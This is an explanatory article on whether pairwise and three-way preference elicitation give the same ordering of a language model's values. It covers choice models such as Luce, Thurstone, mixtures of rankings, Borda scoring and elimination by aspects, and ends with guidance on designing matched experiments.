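# Comparing options two or three at a time: do both give the same ordering of a language model's values?

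## What is measured when a language model is asked to choose

Preference elicitation means working out what a person or system favours from the choices they make. Psychologists, economists and market researchers developed it to study people. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to find out how a model trades off values such as honesty, loyalty and safety when they conflict.

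Researchers start with a list of *options*, which may be abstract values, outcomes, actions, people, or countries. They show the model a few options at a time, record what it picks, and combine the picks into a *value ordering*, a list from most to least preferred. The options that appear together in one question form a *choice set*. Most studies use choice sets of two (*pairwise elicitation*), while *triple-wise elicitation* uses sets of three. For any given model, it is an open question whether the two procedures give the same ordering.

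Pairwise comparisons became standard partly because earlier methods gave unstable results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first gave models questionnaires written for humans, such as political compass tests and personality inventories, and found that the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer format. A choice between two options needs no rating scale, so the model does not have to use "4 out of 5" the same way every time. The researcher can also swap the order of the options and ask again.

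### From single answers to choice probabilities

In a *forced-choice* question, the researcher gives the model two options, labeled A and B, and tells it to pick one, without allowing "both" or "it depends" as answers. The model may answer differently when the researcher repeats the question, as people do. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) gives the two usual explanations for this in people, which are that the person's preference fluctuates or that the options are hard to tell apart.

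In a language model, one source of the variation is known exactly. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are short pieces such as a word or a single letter. Before each token it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, build their measurements on the rule that turns these scores into an answer:

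P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. When τ is near zero, the model almost always produces the token with the highest logit, while at high temperatures the probability spreads out over all tokens.

If a researcher asks a model to choose between honesty and loyalty 100 times and it picks honesty 80 times, the *choice probability* of honesty in that choice set is about 0.8. The odds are 4 to 1, and the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, are about 1.39. Log-odds of zero mean an even split. Log-odds are convenient because, when the answer is a single letter, they equal the difference between the two letters' logits (the model's raw scores) divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the log-odds and raises honesty from 80%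 to about 94%, even though the logits are unchanged. This makes a choice probability hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

Researchers can read the logits directly if a model's weights are public. Otherwise they have to sample answers, which gives an imprecise estimate. With 40 answers split almost evenly, the standard error is about 0.08. Sampling is also the practical method when the model writes out its reasons before it answers, because the reasons differ from run to run and the logits for the final letter reflect only the reasons given in that run.

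Forcing a model to choose can hide the lack of a clear preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Those two answers made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. A forced-choice study would have recorded a winner in each of those cases.

### From choice probabilities to a value ordering

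The simplest way to order the options is by win rate, the share of its comparisons that each option wins. The more common way is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option a single strength and predicts how often A beats B by dividing A's strength by the sum of both strengths. With strengths of 4 for honesty, 2 for safety and 1 for loyalty, the model predicts that honesty beats safety 67% of the time, safety beats loyalty 67% of the time, and honesty beats loyalty 80% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded answers most probable. This produces an ordering for practically any set of answers, including answers that contradict one another.

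The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It is a public website that builds on the method of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Its main boards rank people, companies and countries, so they measure which of these a model favours and do not directly rank values such as honesty and loyalty. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

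Each question shows two names. The people board has four versions of the question: which person the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. The companies board has three versions and the countries board has two. With extended thinking switched off, the model gives a brief reason and then a letter for its choice. The researchers run every pair once in each order and drop refusals and unreadable replies. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and convert the strengths to Elo, the rating scale used in chess. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

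Asking about a pair once in each order gives little evidence about that pair. For a given version of the question, the score can only be 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2. A model that picks one name 75% of the time, whatever the order, will produce a 2–0 score for that name only 56% of the time. The ranking can still be good, because each name is compared with many others and the errors partly cancel. But the dashboard's estimate of how strongly a model prefers one name to another comes mostly from the fitted model, which assumes a single strength per name, and much less from the answers about those two names. Testing whether a particular pair looks different inside a triple requires many more repetitions of that pair. For instance, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) put each pair to the model in four wordings and both orders, and drew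 repeated samples of every combination.

The dashboard's files also use "tie" for two different events, neither of which shows that the model regards the two names as equal. In one, the model changes its pick when the names swap places, which gives each name a win. In the other, the model refuses to answer, which gives neither name anything.

### Rules that choices can keep or break

A ranking summarises choices well only if the choices follow certain rules. One rule, *transitivity*, concerns only choices between pairs. It requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A model that usually picks honesty over safety, and safety over loyalty, should usually pick honesty over loyalty. If it usually picks loyalty over honesty instead, the three choices form a *cycle*, and no ranking of the three values can match them all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in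 *Can LLMs Rank?*, call a three-way cycle the minimal unit of intransitivity.

Other rules connect choice sets of different sizes. One of them, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is in the choice set. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) describes this as the options' relative attractiveness not depending on the composition of the set. If a model picks honesty twice as often as loyalty when those are the only options, it should still do so when safety is added. If safety then gets 40% of the answers, honesty should get 40% and loyalty 20%.

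*Regularity* is a weaker condition than independence. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. If a model chooses honesty over loyalty 67% of the time, adding safety must not raise honesty's share above 67%. A three-way split of 50% honesty, 10% loyalty and 40% safety satisfies regularity but breaks independence, because the odds of honesty against loyalty rise from 2:1 to 5:1. Regularity is commonly viewed as the weakest form of rational choice, according to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a study of how shops should choose their stock.

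A *context effect* is a change in the relative choice of two options caused by the other options in the set. The shift from 2:1 to 5:1 is an example, because the presence of safety makes loyalty look worse next to honesty. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) points out that if people split differently between B and C when the third option is A than when it is D, it no longer makes sense to ask which of B and C they prefer without naming the set.

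Language models need not satisfy independence. The formula for drawing tokens fixes the odds between any two tokens only once the logits are given. Adding safety to the question changes the prompt, which produces new logits for honesty and loyalty as well, so the odds between those two can change. Buchanan and Foster found that a plainly inferior third investment can change the preference between two others.

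Trhlik and colleagues use "context" in another sense, to mean the task around the question, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. They found that models' rankings of countries shifted with the task. This is a problem for anyone who measures values, but it can occur even when every question offers the same two options. A researcher who compares pairs with triples has to hold the task fixed to separate its effect from the effect of adding a third option.

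A *position effect* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label. For example, a model with a position effect might answer "B" whether B stands for honesty or loyalty. Place and label can have separate effects, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites evidence that the label matters more.

Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the answers cancels out a position effect but also hides it. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put one dilemma to Claude Opus 4.8 twenty times in each order, and it answered B all forty times. Averaged over the two orders, each value had a choice probability of 0.50, the same as for a model that favoured neither value. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels were swapped and chose the same value 93% of the time. When an average is near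 one half, the answers in each order therefore need to be checked separately.

### Agreement among pairs, agreement with triples, and behaviour

Three questions are easy to confuse when a study reports that a model has "coherent values": whether its pairwise choices agree with one another (transitivity), whether its three-way choices agree with its pairwise ones, and whether either kind of choice predicts what the model does when given a task.

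A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. A model could rank honesty above safety and safety above loyalty, with no cycles in its pairwise choices, and then pick safety most often when all three appear together. Consistent pairwise choices also don't guarantee the same ordering on the next run. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the options at random and then answers every pair according to the shuffled list. Each run is perfectly transitive, but the orderings may differ widely between runs. When they had models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, Llama's answers contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

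The evidence on whether a model's stated values predict its behaviour depends a good deal on the question format. Mahajan and colleagues compared how models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in written dilemmas. For one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.2 when both parts forced a choice and about 0.7 when the abstract part allowed neutral answers. When both parts allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive answers remained. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour because its twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose, whereas a choice in a written dilemma is still an answer to a question. It also used pairs, so it doesn't show whether triples would have predicted the models' conduct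 better or worse.

In all of this work, "preference" is best read as a pattern of choice. Chawla and colleagues say that a model behaves *as if* it had preference orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Something inside the model may well produce these choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an internal direction in one model, Gemma-3-27B, that controls which of two tasks it picks. The same study warns that the preferences may belong to a persona the model has adopted rather than to the model itself.

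Psychologists have long disagreed about the nature of people's preferences. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, describe two views. On one, people have stable preferences, which each method measures with more or less error. On the other, people construct a preference when asked, partly from the options in front of them. If the first view holds for a language model, a mismatch between pairs and triples means that at least one measurement is inaccurate. If the second holds, both can be accurate records of different choices, and there may be no single ordering to recover.

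### Three ways to answer a triple

With two options, the model's choice of the better one fully determines their order. With three, the researcher can ask for only the favourite (*best-only*), the favourite and the least favourite (*best–worst*), or all three in order (*full ranking*).

If the model picks honesty as the best of honesty, loyalty and safety, it has ranked honesty above the other two but has not ordered loyalty and safety. Repeating the question helps, because loyalty or safety may eventually win, but it can take many repetitions to learn their order. Suppose the model is asked only for the best option 100 times, and it picks honesty 96 times, loyalty 3 times and safety once. The order of loyalty and safety then rests on four answers. If honesty wins all 100 times, the answers provide no information about how the model orders the other two.

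A best–worst answer removes this gap. Mallahi-Karai and Salamat (2026) point out in *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope* that the best and worst of three options determine the whole ranking, since only one option is left for the middle. A best–worst question about three options therefore has six possible answers, one for each order, while a best-only question has three. With four options, two are left in the middle, and a best–worst answer doesn't give their order.

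Picking the best and worst options is a different task from writing out a ranked list, so a model may answer differently even when the two formats capture the same content. Liang and colleagues tested people on ten life values, comparing best–worst choices from sets of five or six with a ranking of all ten. The two orderings largely agreed, and the best–worst results were more repeatable. Because the subjects were human and the sets were larger than triples, the finding is only a reason to test the formats on a model.

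The format also limits which inconsistencies can show up. Three separate pairwise questions can produce a cycle, where the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A full ranking of three options also implies a result for each pair, but those results can't form a cycle because they come from a single ordered list. Counting cycles within each ranking will therefore find none, however erratic the model is. Best-only triples are closest to ordinary pairwise questions, since both ask the model to name one favourite, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the third option. Best–worst and ranked triples give more information per question, but they change the task as well as the number of options.

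## What pairwise choices predict about three-way choices

Pairwise results alone do not determine how a language model will choose among three options. If honesty beats loyalty in 60% of questions, predicting three-way choices also requires an assumption about why loyalty wins the other 40%. Each option's appeal might fluctuate a little from one question to the next, or the language model might have several conflicting rankings and follow a different one each time. Psychologists and economists have turned assumptions like these into *choice models*, which are mathematical descriptions of how someone picks from a set. Some guarantee that pairs and triples give the same order, while in others the two orders can be exact opposites.

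The *pairwise order* of three options A, B and C is the one in which each option wins more than half of its questions against each option below it. The *first-choice order* ranks the same options by how often the language model picks each as the best of the three.

### One strength for each option

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a very simple link between pairs and triples in 1959. The *Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry model to choice sets of any size. Each option has a single strength v, and its choice probability is its share of the total strength in the choice set:

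P(A from {A, B, C}) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C))

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In pairs, A beats B with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, A beats C with probability 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, and B beats C with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. When all three are offered together, A is chosen 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The pairwise and three-way orders must agree because the same strengths determine both.

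A researcher can also use the pairs to predict the three-way choice. If A's odds against B are 5 to 3 and B's odds against C are 3 to 2, the Luce model predicts three-way shares in the ratio 5:3:2. Comparing A with C provides a check, because Luce's *product rule* requires those odds to be 5/3 × 3/2, or 5 to 2. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that the product rule characterises the Luce model when the data contain only pairs. When the data contain every choice set, Luce's choice axiom characterises the model, and this axiom requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. A language model can therefore satisfy the product rule on all its pairs and still violate the Luce model when a third option is added.

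Predictions from pairwise choices become very sensitive to small errors when one option nearly always wins. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The Luce model then implies that A beats B 67% of the time. But if A's true rate against C is 98%, the model implies that A and B tie. A hundred answers are too few to reliably distinguish 98% from 99%, so the prediction for A against B is very unreliable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) proves that this sensitivity grows without limit as the rates approach 0 or 1. It is better to compare A and B directly and use the result to predict how often A is chosen relative to B when all three options are offered.

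Temperature affects the shares but not the order. Halving it squares the strengths, which changes the shares in the example from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 66%, 24% and 11%. A researcher who wants to compare shares as well as orders therefore needs to use the same temperature for pairs and triples.

### A fresh draw for each option

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different model in 1927. In a *Thurstone model*, each option's appeal at any moment is a random draw from a bell curve around its average appeal, and the option with the highest draw is chosen. In the version Thurstone called Case V, all the bell curves have the same width, or *spread*.

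Case V always gives the same order in pairs and triples. Suppose A has a higher average than B, but B wins a particular triple. If we swap the random parts of their draws, A has both the higher average and the random part that let B win, so A wins. Every way for B to win therefore has an equally likely counterpart in which A wins, so A must have the larger share. The same reasoning works for any distribution, not just the bell curve, as long as every option's random part is drawn independently from the same distribution. The two orders can therefore agree even when independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, as it does in Case V.

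The Luce model and Thurstone's Case V model differ only slightly in their predictions for three-way choices. Suppose A beats both B and C 80% of the time, and B and C tie. When all three are offered together, the Luce model predicts that A is chosen 66.7% of the time, and Case V predicts 68.7%. It takes more than 2,000 answers to detect that difference, and both models put the options in the same order.

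Once the spreads differ, the guarantee disappears. Let A, B and C have averages of 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and spreads (standard deviations) of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. With independent draws, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where μ is an option's average, σ is its spread, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The formula gives the following results:

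| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 64% |
| A against C | A wins 54% |
| B against C | B wins 52% |
| A, B and C together | A wins 35%, B wins 20%, C wins 45% |

The pairwise order is A, B, C, yet C wins the triple most often. C's draws usually land far above or far below those of A and B, so C wins close to half of its pairwise choices against each of them. In the triple, C still wins nearly every time it draws high, and A and B split the remaining wins when it draws low. C comes last in about 51% of triples and in the middle in only 5%. For a language model, C might be a value such as loyalty that seems admirable or sinister depending on the situation the model imagines.

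These spreads are extreme, but a milder difference can matter when the averages are close. If all three averages are equal and C's spread is twice that of the others, every pair splits evenly, but C wins about 40% of triples and A and B win about 30% each.

If the spreads were equal, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B, because C's average is further below A's than B's is. In the table, however, A beats B 64% of the time and C only 54%. This pattern is a reason to suspect unequal spreads, but three options are too few to estimate them. Three pairs give three rates, while three averages and three spreads leave four unknowns even after the researcher fixes the scale's zero point and unit.

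Unequal spreads are part of a standard method for measuring language models' values. Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstone model, which estimates an average and a spread for each outcome from pairwise answers alone. The average is the outcome's utility. Their model therefore allows the situation in the table, where the option with the lowest utility wins most triples. Simulating draws from the fitted distributions and counting the winners gives the model's prediction for a triple. The AI Values Dashboard fits a Bradley–Terry model instead, which has no separate spreads, so its strengths can't show which names would do better or worse in a set of three.

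### Several rankings in one language model

In a *mixture of rankings*, each answer follows one of several complete rankings, chosen with fixed probabilities. Each ranking is consistent, so answers to the same question vary only because different rankings apply. A language model might answer this way if some of its runs follow one persona's priorities and others follow another's, but finding out whether it does requires separate tests.

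Suppose the language model follows A-B-C with probability 6/15, C-B-A with probability 5/15 and B-C-A with probability 4/15. The pairwise results are:

- B beats A with probability 9/15.
- B beats C with probability 10/15.
- C beats A with probability 9/15.

The pairwise choices rank B first, C second and A third, with no cycle. When offered all three options, the language model picks A first with probability 6/15, C with 5/15 and B with 4/15, which exactly reverses the pairwise order.

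*Voting paradoxes*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, traces this kind of reversal to an example that Jean-Charles de Borda constructed in 1770 to criticise elections to the French Academy of Sciences. Of twelve voters, five rank the candidates A-C-B, four B-C-A and three C-B-A. Counting only first places gives the order A, B, C. Comparing the candidates in pairs gives the opposite order, C, B, A, because C beats A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4, and B beats A by 7 to 5. The same arithmetic applies if the twelve rankings come from twelve runs of one language model.

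A simple identity explains these reversals. In a ranking of three, the top option beats two others, the middle option beats one and the bottom option beats none. If we add an option's two pairwise rates and rearrange, we get:

first-choice share = sum of its two pairwise rates − 1 + last-choice share

In the 15-part example, A's pairwise rates are 0.4 and 0.4 and its last-choice share is 0.6, so its first-choice share is 0.8 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.4. B has much better pairwise rates, but it never comes last, so its last-choice share adds nothing to its first-choice share. Pairwise rates determine the difference between an option's first-choice and last-choice shares, but not the size of either share. Options that divide opinion therefore do better in best-only triples than in pairs, while compromise options do worse. The same identity explains the result for the option with the wide spread in the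 Thurstone example, which comes last about half the time.

The reversal can occur even when the pairwise rates look ideal. Consider this mixture:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| B-A-C | 37.5% |
| C-A-B | 28.6% |
| A-B-C | 22.5% |
| A-C-B | 11.4% |

A beats B 62.5% of the time, A beats C 71.4% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. These are the same rates that the Luce model produced from strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They satisfy the product rule, and a Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly. But when all three options are offered together, B wins 37.5% of the time, A wins 33.9% and C wins 28.6%. A no longer leads, and no one could have predicted that from any amount of pairwise data on these three options.

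According to the Encyclopedia's entry, adapted from an article by the mathematician Donald Saari, he proved that "anything can happen" for almost any way of scoring the answers. With three options, there are four choice sets (the three pairs and the triple). For any combination of pairwise results, even one that forms a cycle, and any first-choice order for the triple, some mixture of consistent rankings produces all four results at once. With more options, the same holds across all choice sets of two or more options.

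Saari's theorem shows that such mixtures exist, but not how common they are. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) simulated several related paradoxes, including cases where counting only first places gives a different winner from counting first and second places together. The simulations suggested that the most extreme forms are very unlikely in practice. Whether the same holds for a language model depends on how closely its rankings resemble the simulated ones. A few personas with opposed priorities could produce many more reversals than a varied crowd of voters.

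If A beats both B and C more than two-thirds of the time in pairs, A must also be the most frequent first choice among the three. The identity gives A a first-choice share above one-third. B can't come first more often than it beats A, which is less than one-third of the time, and the same is true of C. This result holds for every mixture of rankings, including every Thurstone model, since each set of draws puts the options in some order. If a language model's three-way choices break this rule by more than sampling error, no fixed mixture of rankings can explain its answers. Either the third option changed how the model compared the other two, or the two procedures differed in some other way.

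Under the rule, an option that beats each of its two rivals 51% of the time could be the first choice among all three as little as 2% of the time. That minimum rises to 20% if the option wins each pairing 60% of the time, and to 60% if it wins each 80% of the time. When a study finds different orders in pairs and triples, the options with narrow pairwise margins are therefore the most likely source of the disagreement.

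### Scoring the whole ranking

Borda's remedy was to use the whole ranking instead of only the first place. The *Borda count* for three options gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Applied to the 15-part mixture, with each ranking counted in proportion to its probability, it gives these scores:

| Option | From A-B-C (6) | From C-B-A (5) | From B-C-A (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
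| B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The Borda order is B, C, A, the same as the pairwise order. In Borda's own example, the scores are 15 for C, 11 for B and 10 for A, which again matches the pairwise order.

An option's Borda score in a ranking is the number of options it beats, so its average Borda score is the sum of its pairwise win rates. If the language model draws on the same mixture of rankings in both tasks, ordering the options by win rate therefore gives the same result as ordering them by average Borda score from full rankings of the triple. A best–worst question also gives this order, because scoring 1 for best, 0 for the middle option and −1 for worst equals the Borda score minus 1.

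Saari showed that the Borda count is the only scoring rule of its kind with this connection to pairs. If second place gets anything other than half the points of first place, some mixture of rankings will reproduce Borda's full reversal. The Borda count's advantage grows quickly with the number of options. With six options, counting first places allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations of results across the choice sets as the Borda count does.

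But win rates and pairwise majorities can give different orders. *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* recounts an objection by Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, that more than half of voters may prefer another candidate to the Borda winner. Suppose a language model ranks three options A-B-C 60% of the time and B-C-A 40% of the time. A beats both B and C in 60% of questions, so the pairwise order is A, B, C. The Borda order puts B first, with an average score of 1.4 to A's 1.2, because B always beats C while A often comes last.

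In the Thurstone example with unequal spreads, the same problem affects second and third place. B beats C 52% of the time, but C's two pairwise win rates add up to 0.94 and B's to only 0.88. Ranking by win rate therefore gives A, C, B, as does a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs. Before attributing a mismatch to the third option, a researcher should check that both orderings use the same kind of summary. Comparing majorities in pairs with Borda scores in triples can produce a disagreement even when the underlying answers agree completely.

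The Borda count can't completely reverse the pairwise order, because an option that beats both of the others always scores more than 1 and an option that loses to both always scores less than 1. A count of first places, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that the pairwise winner ranks above the pairwise loser.

### Near-duplicates

Lists of values often contain overlapping options. Suppose a language model is evenly split between loyalty and honesty, and the researcher adds truthfulness, which the language model treats as almost the same as honesty. The language model splits evenly on all three pairs. The Luce model therefore gives all three options the same strength, so each should win one-third of the three-way choices. Loyalty's predicted share falls from one-half to one-third only because honesty is now listed under two names.

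In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a choice model that avoids this. Each option is a set of features, or *aspects*, each with a weight. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left. An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so it doesn't affect the choice.

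In the example, loyalty has one aspect, and honesty and truthfulness share another of equal weight. Half the time, the chooser selects loyalty's aspect, and loyalty wins immediately. The other half of the time, loyalty drops out, and honesty and truthfulness split the wins equally, so each wins one-quarter of the time overall.

Most near-duplicates overlap only in part. Give every option the same total weight, and let s be the fraction of honesty's weight that it shares with truthfulness. Loyalty's share of the triple is then

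P(loyalty) = 1 / (3 − s)

With no overlap, s is 0 and loyalty gets one-third, as in the Luce model. With half the weight in common, loyalty gets 40%, and its share approaches one-half as the overlap becomes complete. All three pairs split evenly whatever the value of s, so s can't be estimated from these pairwise choices. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* that the multinomial logit, the standard statistical form of the Luce model, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

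Overlap can change the order as well as the shares. Suppose honesty and truthfulness are almost perfect duplicates and each beats loyalty 55% of the time. Loyalty is last in the pairwise order, but in the triple, elimination by aspects gives it about 45% and the other two about 27.5% each, so it comes first. The Luce model would keep it last, with 29%. A Thurstone model gives a similar result to elimination by aspects if honesty and truthfulness share most of their random variation. The equal-spread guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes independent draws. Kohli and Jedidi also describe elimination by aspects as a random utility model, which is equivalent to drawing an appeal for each option and choosing the option with the highest. It can therefore produce only results that some mixture of rankings could produce, and the two-thirds rule applies to it.

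A researcher can limit the problem by removing near-synonyms from the list or by adding together the shares of overlapping options. Neither choice model can predict how large the effect is in a given language model, so it has to be measured by experiment.

### Why triples separate choice models that pairs cannot

The Luce model is one member of the Thurstone family of models. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) considered all choice models in which each option's value is a fixed average plus an independent random draw from one common distribution. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had already shown that the *double exponential* distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, reproduces the Luce model exactly for choice sets of every size. Yellott asked whether any other distribution could do the same.

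Different distributions can predict identical pairwise choices, because the winner of a pair depends only on the difference between two draws. The simplest example is the double exponential and its mirror image, which has its long tail on the low side. For averages that correspond to strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both give pairwise rates of 0.625, 0.714 and 0.6. In the triple, the double exponential gives 50%, 30% and 20%, while its mirror image gives 53%, 30% and 17%. Separating 50% from 53% by two standard errors takes about 900 answers to the triple, but no number of pairwise answers can distinguish the two distributions.

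Triples remove the ambiguity. Yellott proved that a choice model from this family matches the Luce model on all pairs and triples of three options only if its draws follow a double exponential distribution. Triples add information because A must beat both B and C with the same draw, so the outcome depends on two differences that share a term. Yellott's proof treats a distribution as a sum of waves, each with a size and a starting point. Pairwise choices determine only the sizes, because subtracting one draw from another cancels the starting points. Choices from triples also determine the starting points, apart from a shift of the whole distribution that affects no choice.

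Pairs are enough to identify the distribution if it is a bell curve, because no other distribution in the family reproduces all the pairwise predictions of Thurstone's Case V. Yellott also conjectured that triples would always identify the distribution, but in a later note gave a counterexample in which two different distributions agree on every choice set of up to three options. The counterexample does not affect the result for the Luce model.

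A choice model can also fit pairwise data well and make an implausible prediction about triples. In a model the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, each option has a threshold, and the chooser's level of excitement varies at random. The chooser picks evenly among the options whose thresholds the excitement exceeds. Yellott notes that this model, the Luce model and Case V all fit Dawkins's pairwise data very well, with nearly identical predictions. For three options, however, Dawkins's model predicts that the least preferred option is chosen exactly two-thirds as often as it is when paired with the favourite. If C beats A 30% of the time, C must win 20% of triples, whether B is almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. In any Thurstone model with a common distribution of draws, making B better always lowers C's share.

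The lopsided shape of the double exponential also matters for best–worst questions. Choosing the lowest draw is the same as flipping every draw and choosing the highest, but a flipped double exponential doesn't follow Luce's rule. Luce proved more generally in 1959 that no Thurstone model with a common distribution can make both best and worst choices follow his rule if the same draws decide both, unless all the options are equally popular. Yellott avoids this by assuming that the chooser reverses only the averages when looking for the worst option and makes new draws from the same distribution. *The Profile Structure for Luce's Choice Axiom* describes geometrically how results differ when the ranking starts from the best option or from the worst. For a study of language models, fitting one set of Luce strengths to best and worst answers together therefore adds an assumption that the best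 answers alone don't need.

### Which choice models guarantee the same order

Each row of the table assumes that the same choice model, with the same settings, describes both the pairwise and the three-way choices. The guarantees no longer hold if adding a third option changes how a language model assesses the other two.

| Choice model | Does the first-choice order always match the pairwise order? | Does the Borda order always match the pairwise order? |
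|---|---|---|
| Luce | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone, equal spreads and independent draws | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone, unequal spreads | No. An option with a wide spread can come last in pairs and first in the triple. | No, but the pairwise winner stays above the pairwise loser. |
| Mixture of rankings | No. A full reversal is possible, but an option that beats both others more than two-thirds of the time stays first. | No, but the pairwise winner stays above the pairwise loser. |
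| Elimination by aspects | Yes if no two options share an aspect that the third lacks. Otherwise, near-duplicates can split their wins and fall behind. | Yes if no two options share an aspect that the third lacks. Otherwise, only the pairwise winner's place above the pairwise loser is certain. |

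## Designing a matched experiment with pairs and triples

A matched experiment gives a language model the same options in pairs and in triples and keeps everything else fixed, including wording, settings and model version. If the two value orderings then differ by more than chance, the researcher can rule out those factors as causes and look at how the model chooses from sets of different sizes.

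### Choosing the options

The first step is to deal with near-duplicate options, because their presence alone can change the order in a triple. The researcher can drop one of the two, or keep both, mark them as overlapping and repeat the analysis without one. The researcher has to identify near-duplicates by what the words mean, since pairwise results can't reveal them.

The choice of options also affects how much their position in the list matters. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) compared résumés and paint colours in pairs and triples, and picked close competitors. Each option in a triple had won in at least one of the six possible orders. This makes position effects easy to study but gives little evidence of how common they are in an ordinary list. Chawla and colleagues avoided close competitors in a task about city populations by skipping any city whose population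 was within 3,000 of the last selected city's. A study of values should keep its close competitors, because pairs and triples are most likely to order them differently.

### One template for both formats

The question should be worded the same way for pairs and triples. For example, "Which of these values matters most to you?" works for both, but "Which of the two is better?" works only for pairs.

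Small changes in wording can alter a model's position effect. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B, which should each get half the probability. With the main prompt, Gemma 2 9B's average imbalance was equivalent to a 60–40 split. A rewording with more neutral verbs and nouns increased it to about 91–9. For Ministral 3 8B, a compact table layout reduced the imbalance from about 96–4 to 64–36. A study that uses several wordings should therefore use each one equally often for pairs and triples, with the same system prompt.

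Pairs and triples also need to use the same reasoning setting. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models write an explanation before answering, the estimated position effect grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first option's advantage rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, which means the model would choose the first of two equally attractive options 93% of the time instead of 54%.

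Temperature should be the same in both formats and well above zero. At temperature zero, the three models that Yin and colleagues tested chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every pairwise colour comparison. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour group showed a significant preference for one colour.

An example from the same study shows why. Suppose option *a* is worth 5 to the model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins, which hides the preference for *b*. If the model's valuation of the first option also varies uniformly by up to 0.4 in either direction, *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. The average is 62.5%, which reveals the preference.

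### Labels and orders

Swapping two options can change their places, their labels or both. Buchanan and Foster always labelled the first portfolio A and the second B, so swapping them cancels the effects of place and label but can't separate the two. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, kept each label attached to its option. This isolates the effect of place, but an option with a favoured label keeps that advantage in every order.

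Drawing new letters at random for every prompt avoids both problems. Chawla and colleagues' published algorithm instead gives each pair two random letters and keeps them in all of that pair's prompts. This spreads the effect of any preference for particular letters across the whole list, but such a preference can still distort the result for a single pair.

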